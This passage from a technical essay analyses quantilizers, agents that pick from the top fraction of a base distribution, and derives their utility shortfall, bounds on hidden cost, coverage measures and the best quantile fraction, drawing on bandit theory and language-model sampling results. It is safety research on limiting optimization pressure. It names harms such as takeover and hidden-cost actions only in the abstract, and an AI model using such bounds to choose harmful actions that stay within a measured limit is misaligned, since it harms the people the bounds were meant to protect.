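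The post assumes a base distribution of random strategies, in which a strategy that takes n bits to specify has probability roughly 2^−n. The best strategy of at most n bits then has a base probability of at least 2^−(n+c), where c is a constant. A quantilizer with q equal to that probability never picks a worse strategy, because strategies at least as good fill the top fraction q.

The post's argument for the converse uses a fixed pseudo-random program that lists strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one entry in 2^n belongs to the top fraction 2^−n, so the chance that none of the first 8 × 2^n entries does is about one in 3,000. The optimizer can almost always specify a strategy from the top fraction by giving its position in the list, which takes n bits plus a constant. Such a strategy is only sure to reach the threshold, which is lower than the top-q average. But the optimizer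 can choose the best entry within its range, and a few extra bits will usually make up the difference.

A similar comparison works for other base distributions, including human behaviour. Suppose a perfect optimizer must pick one of N samples from the base distribution. It can choose an action only if that action is among the samples, so the action's probability is at most N times its base probability. By the optimality proof, a quantilizer with q = 1/N does at least as well on average. One reply to the post described a quantilizer with q = 0.25 over human actions as a human imitator combined with a superintelligence that can output only two bits.

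itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers are a failure. The reason given is that people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally not satisfied with that approach.

The equivalence covers stated utility but not hidden cost, so it does not support this conclusion. An optimizer with seven bits of output can select any of 128 outputs. If one of those is a command that people never give, the base cost k does not limit the harm it could do. If all 128 are samples from a trusted base distribution, the expected hidden cost is at most 128k, since the chosen sample cannot cost more than all of them together. Dissatisfaction with restricting outputs in general is therefore not a reason to reject quantilizers.

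The unspecified constant is another weakness. Each bit doubles the limit on hidden cost, so a constant of 10 bits would multiply the limit by 1,024. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which corresponds to 6.6 bits, the constant could matter more than q.

The post's pessimism is more justified when the base distribution consists of random strategies. If a useful plan takes 1,000 bits to specify, the quantilizer needs a q of around 2^−1000 to find it. A harmful plan of the same length has about the same base probability, so at that q the cap no longer prevents the quantilizer from taking it every time. If the base distribution is human behaviour, it already contains many useful plans, so q can be much larger. The same reply gave the example of a coffee-making robot, which random motor commands would leave twitching on the floor. People steering it with a joystick might succeed about half the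 time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 over their actions would then succeed every time if it ranked the actions correctly.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 adds fewer than seven bits of selection to what people already do, which limits its usefulness because it will rarely find a plan that people would almost never produce. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that a quantilizer built on a language model trained on human text is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Even this small amount of selection takes a lot of computation, since the simplest method draws about 1/q samples and keeps the best. Jermyn thinks that using larger models and training them for longer would probably improve capabilities more for the same computation.

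## How far a quantilizer falls below the best available action

A quantilizer's shortfall is the average gap in utility between the best action and the actions in its top fraction q. The shortfall depends on how much base probability lies on actions nearly as good as the best. If at least a fraction q of the base distribution is within a small distance of the best utility, the shortfall is at most that distance. If the best action is extremely rare and no other action comes close to it in utility, the quantilizer misses almost all of that action's value at any moderate q.

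### The exact shortfall

Let U* be the highest stated utility among the actions the base distribution can produce. Because the quantilizer's probabilities sum to 1, its shortfall is

- U* − Σ Q(a)U(a) = Σ Q(a)(U* − U(a)) = (1/q) × ∫ (U* − u(p)) dp, with p running from 1 − q to 1.

As before, u(p) is the utility that a share p of the base distribution does not exceed. In the ten-action example with q = 0.25, the quantilizer takes actions with utilities 0, 1 and 2 below the best action's, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its expected shortfall is 0.8.

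A second form of the formula uses the near-optimal mass M(ε), which is the base probability of all actions whose stated utility is within ε of U*. The quantilizer takes one of these actions with probability M(ε)/q, or with certainty once M(ε) reaches q. The average of any nonnegative quantity equals the integral, over all levels, of the probability that the quantity exceeds the level. Applying this to the gap gives

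- shortfall = ∫ max(0, 1 − M(ε)/q) dε, with ε running from 0 upwards.

In the same example, M(ε) is 0.1 for ε below 1, 0.2 for ε from 1 up to 2, and at least 0.3 after that, so the integral is again 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The integrand is zero once M(ε) reaches q, so actions below the quantilizer's threshold don't affect the shortfall.

### Why q alone guarantees almost nothing

Suppose a safe has a six-digit code and the base distribution is typing six digits at random. Opening the safe is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks the right code first still types it with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, because its top 1% also contains 9,999 wrong codes. Its shortfall is 0.9999. To open the safe half the time, it would need q = 1/500,000, which raises the limit on hidden cost to 500,000k.

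If one action with base probability δ is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, the shortfall is 1 − δ/q for any q of at least δ. For any fixed q, a small enough δ brings the shortfall as close to 1 as we like. Choosing q therefore guarantees only that the shortfall is smaller than the whole range of utilities, and sampling directly from the base distribution guarantees this too.

Knowing the base distribution's average utility as well doesn't help much. If every action except the rare one is worth 0.6, the average is about 0.6 and the shortfall is nearly 0.4, the same as from sampling directly from the base distribution. Upper bounds on the quantilizer's utility based on the mean and standard deviation don't help either, because they only give a minimum for the shortfall.

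Jermyn gives a less artificial case in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A system that acts as a good person would is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. If a solution has a base probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10 million.

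*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects any limit on the amount of optimization to reduce performance significantly, because the limit restricts all of the agent's planning and execution. This is right for the safe and for quantum chemistry, but too pessimistic for tasks that people already do well fairly often, where a quantilizer may give up little or no expected utility.

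### How near-optimal mass limits the shortfall

If M(ε) is at least q, the top q fraction contains only actions within ε of the best, so the shortfall is at most ε. If the best actions have a total base probability of at least q, the shortfall is zero. In the ten-action example, actions within 1 of the best have a total base probability of 0.2, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 has a shortfall of at most 1, and its actual shortfall is 0.5.

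A small shortfall also requires the base distribution to put enough probability on near-optimal actions. If the average gap is ε, the quantilizer takes actions with gaps of 2ε or more at most half the time. At least half of its probability is therefore on actions within 2ε of the best, so M(2ε) must be at least q/2. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a shortfall of 0.1 only if actions within 0.2 of the best have a total probability of at least 0.005 under the base distribution.

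The simplest case is a task that either succeeds or fails, with success worth 1. If the base distribution succeeds with probability p, the quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q, up to a maximum of 1, and its shortfall is

- max(0, 1 − p/q).

If people succeed 5% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds half the time and one with q = 0.05 always succeeds. Lowering q further adds nothing to stated utility and raises the limit on hidden cost. The safe example works the same way, with a success rate of one in a million.

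Designers can estimate p by watching people attempt the task. When utility varies by degrees, the shortfall is harder to estimate because the best action may never have appeared in any sample, leaving U* unknown. Designers then need some assumption about how the total probability of actions within a given distance of the best grows with that distance.

### The shape of the upper tail

A common assumption is that M(ε) = C × ε^β for small ε, where C and β are positive constants. A small β means that actions very close to the best are fairly common, and a large β means that they are rare. To find the shortfall, we can solve C × ε^β = p for ε. The best share p of the base distribution then has a gap of at most (p/C)^(1/β). Averaging this gap over the top fraction q gives

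- shortfall = (1/q) × ∫ (p/C)^(1/β) dp, with p running from 0 to q, = (β/(β + 1)) × (q/C)^(1/β).

The formula is exact if the power law holds down to the quantilizer's threshold. When utility is uniform between 0 and 1, C and β are both 1 and the shortfall is q/2, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.95. For β above 1, the result also follows from Norton and colleagues' formula for the generalized Pareto distribution, with the shape parameter set to −1/β. This family of distributions includes tails with an upper end as well as power laws without one.

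Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, study how to find a good option among infinitely many with a limited number of trials. They assume only that M(ε) lies between two multiples of ε^β, a slightly weaker condition that they describe as standard in their field. The quantilizer's shortfall then lies between the values that the formula gives for the two multiples, so it still shrinks at the rate q^(1/β).

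Their results on searching have the same exponent when β is 2 or more. After n noisy trials, no method can guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than n^(−1/β), which matches the quantilizer's rate if n is 1/q. For β below 2, noise in the trials limits the rate to n^(−1/2). A quantilizer that already knows each action's expected utility doesn't have this limit.

To halve the shortfall, designers have to divide q by 2^β, which multiplies the limit on hidden cost by the same factor. The limit rises by about 40% if β = 0.5, doubles if β = 1, and rises 32-fold if β = 5. Carpentier and Valko also prove that a learner can estimate β from samples accurately enough for their method to work when β isn't known in advance, so designers might be able to find out which case applies.

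### The effect of dimension

Suppose an action consists of d adjustable numbers, such as machine settings, and stated utility has a smooth peak at one combination of them. Near the peak, utility falls off roughly with the square of the distance. The actions within ε of the best therefore fill an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). If the base distribution is spread fairly evenly around the peak, near-optimal mass grows in the same way, and β = d/2. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) prove this in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* for a single peak away from the edges of the range.

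Halving the shortfall therefore requires dividing q by 2^(d/2). With 20 dimensions the factor is 1,024, so a guaranteed upper limit of 10k on the hidden cost rises to 10,240k.

The formula is exact for the example in the table. The base distribution is uniform over a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and utility is 1 minus the squared distance from the centre, so C = 1 and utilities range from 0 to 1.

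| Dimensions | β | Shortfall at q = 1 | Shortfall at q = 0.1 | Shortfall at q = 0.01 | Rise in cost limit when the shortfall halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 2-fold |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 32-fold |
| 20 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1,024-fold |

To reduce the shortfall to 0.1, a quantilizer needs a q of 0.2 in two dimensions and about one in 4 billion in 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the limit on hidden cost is then about 4 billion times k, which is far too high to be a useful guarantee.

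A sharp peak is worse than a smooth one. If utility falls in proportion to the distance from the best action, the near-optimal region shrinks in proportion to ε in every direction. Then β = d, and halving the shortfall in 20 dimensions raises the cost limit about a millionfold. The same happens if utility is linear and the best action is in a corner of the allowed range, with every setting at its limit.

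The power law can also be too optimistic at realistic values of q. In *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022) placed a target at random in a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They calculated how many random points are needed for a 90% chance that at least one lands within 0.9 of the target. The usual formula gives 734, but the true number is about 54,000. The formula counts the full volume of a ball around the target, and much of that ball lies outside the cube, where there are no points.

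If a quantilizer's base distribution is uniform over the same cube, the formula overstates near-optimal mass and so understates the shortfall. Even if the peak is at the cube's center, a ball around it fits inside the cube only up to a radius of 0.5, and a ball of that size holds about one 40-millionth of the volume. With a round peak, the power law is therefore exact only when q is below that fraction, where the limit on hidden cost is more than 40 million times k.

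However, the rarity of good actions depends on the number of dimensions in which utility changes, which may be much smaller than the number of settings. A setting that barely affects utility near the peak does not make good actions any rarer. Lourie and colleagues measured this number of dimensions for hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate. They drew settings at random from fixed ranges, trained a model with each combination, and fitted a distribution to the resulting scores. The distribution they drew settings from corresponds to a quantilizer's base distribution.

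The effective number of dimensions was below the nominal number in every experiment. It was 2 (β = 1) for three image classifiers, where the search varied seven settings, and 1 (β = 0.5) for two language classifiers, where it varied five. For the image classifiers, halving the shortfall would double the cost limit. With seven effective dimensions, it would multiply the limit by about 11. A power law with some random noise added fitted at least the best 18% of settings for every model, and as much as the best 57% for one, so it would cover most values of q that designers are likely to consider.

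Hyperparameter search is a favourable case, because people choose the ranges around values they already expect to work. A long computer program or a business plan has far more parts, and many of them may matter. Lourie and colleagues found that the effective number stayed the same when they trained a different model with the same search ranges. If that holds more widely, designers could measure β on a small-scale version of a task before setting q for the full-scale one.

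They also used the fitted curve to predict results that random search had not reached. The curve, fitted to only 48 training runs, gave informative confidence bands for the best score after more than 48 runs, whereas bands that assumed no shape became useless after eight. Designers could estimate U* and the shortfall in the same way. But a fitted curve describes only the tail that the sample comes from. If one action in a million is far better than the rest, like the right code for the safe, 48 runs will almost certainly show no sign of it.

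### Utilities with no upper limit

If utility follows a normal, exponential or power-law distribution, then for every action there is a better one. U* is therefore infinite, as is the shortfall at every q above zero. Since no action is best, there is also no maximizer to compare the quantilizer with.

The quantilizer's own average can still be finite. Take a Pareto distribution, a power law in which every utility is at least m and the chance of a utility above x is (m/x)^a. From Norton and colleagues' formula,

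- top-q average = m × (a/(a − 1)) × q^(−1/a), if a is greater than 1.

With m = 1, a = 2.5 and q = 0.01, the average is 10.5. A real agent chooses among finitely many actions, so its best action has a finite utility, which depends mostly on how rare the rarest actions are. If the rarest action has a base probability of about one in a million, the best utility is around 250. If it has a base probability of one in a billion, the best is around 4,000. The shortfall grows from about 240 to nearly 4,000, although the quantilizer does almost the same thing in both cases.

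Research on searching among infinitely many options often avoids this problem by replacing the best value with a high quantile. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2018) counts an option as good enough if its average reward is within ε of the value that only the top fraction ρ of options exceeds. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) sets a similar target. By this standard, with ρ = q, a quantilizer has no shortfall, because every action it takes is at or above the threshold. Its average utility is a/(a − 1) times the threshold under the Pareto distribution, or about 1.7 times for a = 2.5. Under an exponential distribution that starts at zero, its average exceeds the threshold by the base distribution's mean.

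Designers can choose a stricter quantile as the standard, such as the utility that only one action in a million exceeds. They can also compare two quantilizers. With a = 2.5, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average utility from 10.5 to 26.4, and this difference doesn't depend on where the list of actions ends.

We can also compare ranks by finding how far up the ranking an action must be for its utility to equal the quantilizer's average. That action is at the top q/2 for a uniform distribution, the top q/2.7 for an exponential one, and the top q/3.6 for the Pareto distribution with a = 2.5. With q = 0.01, between one in 200 and one in 360 base actions would therefore do at least as well as the quantilizer does on average, depending on the distribution. Rank doesn't measure how much utility lies further up, but for these distributions it gives a similar answer whether or not utility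 has an upper limit.

If a is 1 or less, a quantilizer and a copy of the base distribution both have infinite average utility, but their medians still differ. The quantilizer's median action is at the cutoff for the top q/2 of the base distribution, where the utility under the Pareto distribution is m × (2/q)^(1/a). With a = 1 and q = 0.01, its median utility is 200m, compared with 2m for a copy of the base distribution.

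## How the loss depends on the base distribution

A quantilizer can match a better policy only if its base distribution assigns enough probability to that policy's actions. If an expert takes some action 50% of the time and the base distribution gives it a probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most 10% of the time. Coverage, the amount of probability that the base distribution puts on the better policy's actions, determines the most that a quantilizer can lose to that policy under any utility function. MIRI warns that quantilizing depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution.

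### The worst-case loss against a better policy

Let π* be any policy, such as an expert's or a maximizer's, and suppose that stated utility lies between 0 and R. Over all such utility functions, the most that the quantilizer can lose to π* is R × E, where

- E = Σ max(0, π*(a) − γ(a)/q).

Each term is the probability that π* gives an action beyond what the cap allows.

To show that the loss is at most R × E, we build a rule P that obeys the cap and overlaps with π* as much as possible. P first gives each action the smaller of π*(a) and γ(a)/q. These probabilities sum to 1 − E, so a probability of E remains to be assigned. The caps sum to 1/q, which is at least 1, so the remainder can go to actions still below their caps without exceeding them. P and π* then differ only in where they put a probability of E, so their expected utilities differ by at most R × E. The quantilizer does at least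 as well as P because no rule under the cap has higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

For some utility function, the quantilizer loses exactly this much. Let A be the set of actions where π* exceeds the cap, and let utility be R on A and 0 elsewhere. Then π* has expected utility R × π*(A) and the quantilizer has expected utility R × γ(A)/q, so the difference is R × E.

For example, suppose π* takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the base distribution takes them with probabilities 0.002, 0.01 and 0.1. With q = 0.01, the cap on the first action is 0.2, so π* exceeds it by 0.3. The other two caps are 1 or more and have no effect. The quantilizer therefore loses at most 30% of the utility range. The loss disappears once 1/q reaches the largest ratio of π*(a) to γ(a). That ratio is 250 here, so there is no loss when q is 0.004 or less.

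If π* always takes a single best action, and that action has probability p under the base distribution, the worst-case loss is R × max(0, 1 − p/q). This equals the actual shortfall on a task that either succeeds or fails. In the ten-action example with q = 0.2, utilities span a range of 9, so the worst-case loss is 4.5. The actual shortfall is only 0.5, because the second-best action is nearly as good. If the base distribution never takes the best action, p is zero and the worst-case loss is the whole range for any q.

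Information theorists call E the E_γ divergence, where γ stands for the level 1/q rather than a base distribution. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use it to study how closely one can imitate a target distribution by picking one of n samples from another distribution. However the sample is picked, its distribution obeys the cap for q = 1/n, so it differs from the target by at least E at level n.

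A single number can summarize coverage for every q. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses C = Σ π*(a)²/γ(a), the average of π*(a)/γ(a) under the better policy π*. Since max(0, x − n) is never more than x²/(4n), the worst-case loss is at most R × C × q/4. In the three-action example, C is 134.4, so this bound is 34% of the range, close to the true worst-case loss of 30%.

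Some theoretical work makes the much stronger assumption that the ratio is limited for every policy and every output. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), which concerns language models trained on human feedback, calls this "global coverage". If the limit is 1/q, a quantilizer loses nothing to any policy. But every possible output must then have a base probability of at least q, so 1/q can't be smaller than the number of outputs. For texts of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, that number is 10^80, so the limit on hidden cost is at least 10^80 times k. Designers can realistically hope to cover only particular policies.

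### Good actions, base cost and where the cost lies

A base distribution that often produces successful actions can still be a poor choice, because those actions may also be the harmful ones. Suppose success at a task is worth 1, and an action drawn from the base distribution succeeds with probability 0.01 and has an expected cost of 0.02. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then always succeeds, but its true utility is 1 if only the failures do harm and −1 if only the successes do.

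The probability of good actions, the base cost, and the overlap between good actions and harmful ones can vary separately. For example, cautious beginners may do little harm but rarely succeed. Skilled people may succeed often, and their successes may be harmless or depend on cutting corners that the stated utility ignores. Designers can count successes, but the base cost and the overlap involve harms they haven't written down.

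### The cost limit at full success

The largest q at which a quantilizer always takes the best action is p, and at that q its expected hidden cost is at most k/p. This limit equals the expected total hidden cost of drawing actions from the base distribution until the best one comes up, which takes 1/p draws on average.

Suppose one base distribution takes the best action with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.01, and both have the same base cost, k. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes the best action 10% of the time with the first distribution and always with the second. The limit on hidden cost is 100k in both cases. For the quantilizer to always take the best action with the first distribution, the designers must lower q to 0.001, which raises the limit to 1,000k.

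The same ratio, k/p, determines what a quantilizer can achieve when the designers' limit on hidden cost is too low for full success. If they set the limit at L, where L is at least k, they choose q = k/L. The quantilizer then takes the best action with probability L/(k/p), up to a maximum of 1.

A base distribution with a lower p can therefore be better. For example, one distribution might have p = 0.01 and k = 0.02, so that k/p is 2, and another might have p = 0.001 and k = 0.001, so that k/p is 1. If the designers accept a hidden cost of at most 0.5, the quantilizer can succeed 25% of the time with the first distribution and 50% of the time with the second.

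The ratio leaves out where the cost lies, so the quantilizer's actual hidden cost may be far below k/p.

### Diluting the base distribution

Suppose the designers make a new base distribution from one tenth of the old one and nine tenths harmless actions that achieve nothing. This divides both p and k by 10, so k/p stays the same. If p was 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 now succeeds 10% of the time instead of always.

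The designers can reverse the loss by dividing q by 10 too. Each useful action then has the same γ(a)/q as before, so the quantilizer behaves exactly as it did with the old distribution, and the limit on its hidden cost is the same. We therefore can't tell much about how strongly an agent optimizes from a value such as q = 0.01 unless we also know the base distribution.

If the useless actions are as harmful on average as the old ones, k stays the same. At q = 0.001 the limit on expected harm is then 10 times higher than before the dilution, even though the quantilizer never takes the useless actions and behaves as it did before.

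### Adding an expert

Mixing an expert's actions into the base distribution can greatly raise p. Suppose actions from the base distribution succeed with probability p = 0.001 and have an average hidden cost of k = 0.001, while the expert's actions succeed half the time and have an average hidden cost of 0.05. If the expert supplies 2% of the new distribution, p rises to about 0.011 and k to about 0.002. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of success rises from 10% to 100%, while the limit on its expected hidden cost only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

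The new k/p always lies between the expert's ratio and the original one, so adding the expert improves the ratio only if the expert does less hidden harm per success. If this expert's average hidden cost were 5, the limit at q = 0.01 would be about 10. That is a real possibility if serious damage takes skill, as Marklund and colleagues argue.

If the expert's share of the mixture is at least q, then γ(a)/q is at least the expert's probability of taking a, for every action a, and the worst-case loss against the expert is zero. This holds even if the designers don't know which tasks the expert is good at.

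The method of mixing determines whether the base distribution keeps actions that only the expert takes. A weighted average keeps them, but a weighted geometric mean would discard them, because it gives zero probability to any action that one of the models never takes. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the best policy for an agent that is penalized for departing from several reference models at once, and that policy starts from a weighted geometric mean of the models' distributions.

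Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a comparable improvement in language models. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved more problems, for any given number of attempts, after developers trained it on reasoning written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This training changes the whole distribution rather than mixing two distributions, and the experiment measured only correct answers, so we can't infer from it what happens to k/p.

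### Errors in a learned base distribution

In practice, designers would probably have to learn the base distribution from examples. Suppose that the learned version overstates some actions' probabilities, but none by more than a factor of r. The quantilizer gives each action at most 1/q times its learned probability, which is at most r × γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up, as in the original proof, gives a limit on hidden cost of

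- r × k/q.

With q = 0.01 and r = 3, the limit is 300k instead of 100k.

A single action whose probability is badly overstated can make r enormous, and if people never take that action, r is infinite. The designers can still bound the expected harm if such actions are rare and the harm any action can do is limited. Let r now be a chosen threshold, ε the total learned probability of actions whose overstatement exceeds r, and M the greatest hidden harm any action can do. The quantilizer takes those actions with probability at most ε/q, so its expected harm is at most r × k/q + M × ε/q. If ε is one in a million and q = 0.01, the probability of taking one of them is at most 1 in 10,000 per choice.

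A quantilizer loses expected utility when the learned distribution gives a good action too little probability. If the learned distribution gives the best action a tenth of its true probability, the quantilizer needs a q 10 times smaller to take that action as often as it would under the true distribution.

A learned distribution may give rare actions a probability of zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that sets the probability of an event to its frequency in the training data. If the best action has a true probability of 0.001, it has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 training examples. The model then gives it a probability of zero, and the quantilizer cannot choose it at any q.

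### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues measure understatement with the coverage profile, Cov_N, which is the probability that a response drawn from a target distribution is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. In the three-action example, Cov_100 is 0.5, because only the first action is at least 100 times as likely under the target.

The profile gives a range for the quantilizer's worst-case loss against the target:

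- R × ½ × Cov_(2/q) ≤ worst-case loss ≤ R × Cov_(1/q).

The upper limit holds because an action adds to the loss only if its ratio exceeds 1/q, and then adds at most its probability. The lower limit holds because an action with a ratio of 2/q or more exceeds its cap by at least half its probability. For the three actions at q = 0.01, the limits are 25% and 50%, and the actual loss is 30%. Chen and colleagues prove similar limits for best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

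A quantilizer with a learned base distribution needs people's answers to cover the task and the model to cover those answers. Suppose that people answer correctly 10% of the time, and that the model understates the probability of 1% of their answers by a factor of 100 or more. Those answers could all be correct. Chen and colleagues prove a rule for combining coverage profiles, which implies that the model may give as many as 10% of correct answers less than a thousandth of the probability they would have if people answered only correctly. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could therefore lose up to 10% of the utility range.

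A model can fit its training data better on average while its coverage gets worse. In one experiment, a small language model had to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs, the right path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The model couldn't learn to tell the two types apart. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probabilities and the model's, fell throughout training. Coverage was best partway through and then declined, as the model fitted the common type better and the rare type worse. Choosing the version with the best average fit would therefore have produced a worse base distribution.

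Computing the coverage profile requires the true probabilities behind the data, which are usually unknown unless the data come from another model. The profile also ignores cases where a model gives an action too much probability. For example, a model that puts 1% of its probability on actions people never take, and otherwise copies people exactly, has nearly perfect coverage, but k does not bound the hidden cost of a quantilizer that uses it.

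### How often language models find a correct answer

Researchers often sample many answers from a language model and check whether any of them is right. If we treat the model's ordinary output as the base distribution and assume that stated utility ranks right answers above wrong ones, these tests show how small q would have to be for a quantilizer to give a right answer.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems. It solved 10.2% of them with one attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. If the model solves a particular problem in 10.2% of attempts, a quantilizer needs q = 0.102 to solve it every time, which limits the hidden cost to about 10 times k.

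Many of the problems have success rates far below this average. If the model had a 10.2% chance on every problem, 256 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but 31% remained unsolved. A problem with a 1% success rate has only about an 8% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. At least about a quarter of the problems must therefore have success rates below 1%, and full success on those requires a limit above 100k.

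An average over few problems can be even more misleading. In *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) ran the leading models of early 2026 on 25 research-level mathematics problems, 100 times per problem, and the best models averaged 6%. If every problem had a 6% success rate, q = 0.06 would be enough for all 25. But the models might instead have solved one or two problems nearly every time and the rest never.

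A quantilizer with q = 1/n does at least as well as picking the best of n samples, so results for many attempts give a lower bound on its performance. With q = 1/256, it would solve at least 69.1% of the competition problems on average, with a limit of 256k. On a problem where a single sample succeeds with probability p, the quantilizer succeeds with probability min(np, 1). *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) gives a corresponding upper bound for any method that draws n answers without changing the distribution of each one. A method reaches this bound if no two answers in a batch are ever both right.

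The better model to use as a base distribution can depend on q. Yue and colleagues also tested the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This training raised its success rate with one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered its rate within 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model is clearly better at q = 1 and may be worse at q = 1/256.

Very hard problems are common enough that a quantilizer needs a very small q to be highly reliable. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that for most models it examined, the share of problems with a success rate p below q is roughly proportional to q^b when q is small. Averaging max(0, 1 − p/q) over problems distributed this way shows that the quantilizer's failure rate is also proportional to q^b. If b = 0.5, halving the failure rate requires dividing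 q by 4, which quadruples the limit on hidden cost.

They found the same pattern when people tried to get models to comply with harmful requests, so rare harms may be as hard to measure as rare successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) estimates both by fitting a distribution of success rates across problems and spending more samples on the hardest ones. Its predictions were much closer to the results of 10,000 samples per problem than those of earlier methods. This could help designers who want averages over many tasks, but it doesn't give a reliable p or k for a single task.

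p can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model given 128 new attempts solved about 19.5% of the problems it had failed 128 times in a row. If those problems were all equally hard, p would be about 0.0017, and full success would require a limit of about 590k.

The way developers draw answers from a model also changes p. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) found that six answers from a deterministic method solved 10–29% of problems that models had failed in six random attempts. But six attempts are too few to show that a right answer is rare, since all six fail 53% of the time when p = 0.1.

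In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) give stronger evidence. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and typically drew 1,500 answers per problem at each setting. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives the same answer, so p is 0 or 1 and q makes no difference. If the zero-temperature answer is wrong, the success rate usually rises to a single peak as the temperature increases, then falls towards zero as the output becomes incoherent.

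Designers could therefore choose the temperature that gives the highest p. A temperature with half the peak success rate doubles the 1/q needed for full success. Orly and colleagues found that the range of temperatures that reach at least half the peak rate narrows only slowly as problems get harder. They didn't measure harmful outputs. A higher temperature makes unlikely outputs more common, including harmful ones, so it could raise k faster than p.

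Selecting among a weak model's attempts can achieve as much as sampling once from a stronger model. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model, Tmax-9B, completed 55.1% of a set of command-line tasks on the first attempt and 84.0% within 32 attempts. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed 72.8% on the first attempt. If it could recognize success, a quantilizer with q = 1/32 over the small model's attempts would complete more tasks than a single attempt by GLM-5.2. But its hidden cost could be up to 32 times the small model's base cost, so it is guaranteed a lower hidden cost than GLM-5.2 only if the small model's base cost is less than 1/32 of GLM-5.2's.

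## Choosing the quantile fraction to guarantee true utility

Designers who know the base cost k can calculate which quantile fraction guarantees the most true utility. A quantilizer obtains the top-q average in stated utility, and its expected hidden cost is at most k/q, so

- guaranteed value = top-q average − k/q.

Lowering q raises both terms, so the best q usually lies between copying the base distribution and maximizing. If designers measure hidden cost in the same units as utility, they don't have to decide separately how much of it to accept.

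The table shows the guaranteed value at several values of q for the ten-action example with a base cost of 2.

| q | Top-q average | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The best choice is q = 0.6, which is much less selective than the q = 0.2 used so far.

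### The condition for the best q

As shown earlier, raising the cap 1/q increases the top-q average at a rate equal to the average excess of utility over the threshold t. It increases the limit on hidden cost at a rate of k. Designers should therefore keep raising the cap until the two rates are equal:

- Σ γ(a) max(U(a) − t, 0) = k.

The left side equals q × (top-q average − t), because only the actions in the top fraction exceed the threshold. Dividing both sides by q and rearranging gives

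- t = top-q average − k/q.

At the best q, the utility of the marginal action kept therefore equals the guaranteed value. With few actions, the two may not match exactly, but the quantilizer should still keep every action worth more than the guaranteed value and drop the rest. In the table, the best guaranteed value is 4.17, so the quantilizer keeps the actions worth 5 to 10.

The same condition applies to a shopper who pays k to see each offer and accepts the first one worth at least t. If a fraction q of offers are that good, the shopper sees 1/q offers on average, which costs k/q on average. The shopper should accept any offer worth more than the expected net value of continuing to look.

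No other rule can guarantee more true utility than the best quantilizer. Let v be the value that quantilizer guarantees, and suppose every action with U(a) > v has a hidden cost of exactly U(a) − v. By the condition above, this cost averages k over the base distribution, so it is consistent with what the designers know. No action then has a true utility above v, so no rule can average more than v. Carey proves the same result differently, by extending a proof of Taylor's.

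### Uniform utility and harder tails

If stated utility is uniform between 0 and 1, the top-q average is 1 − q/2 and the threshold is 1 − q. Setting the threshold equal to the guaranteed value gives q/2 = k/q, so

- best q = √(2k), and guaranteed value = 1 − √(2k).

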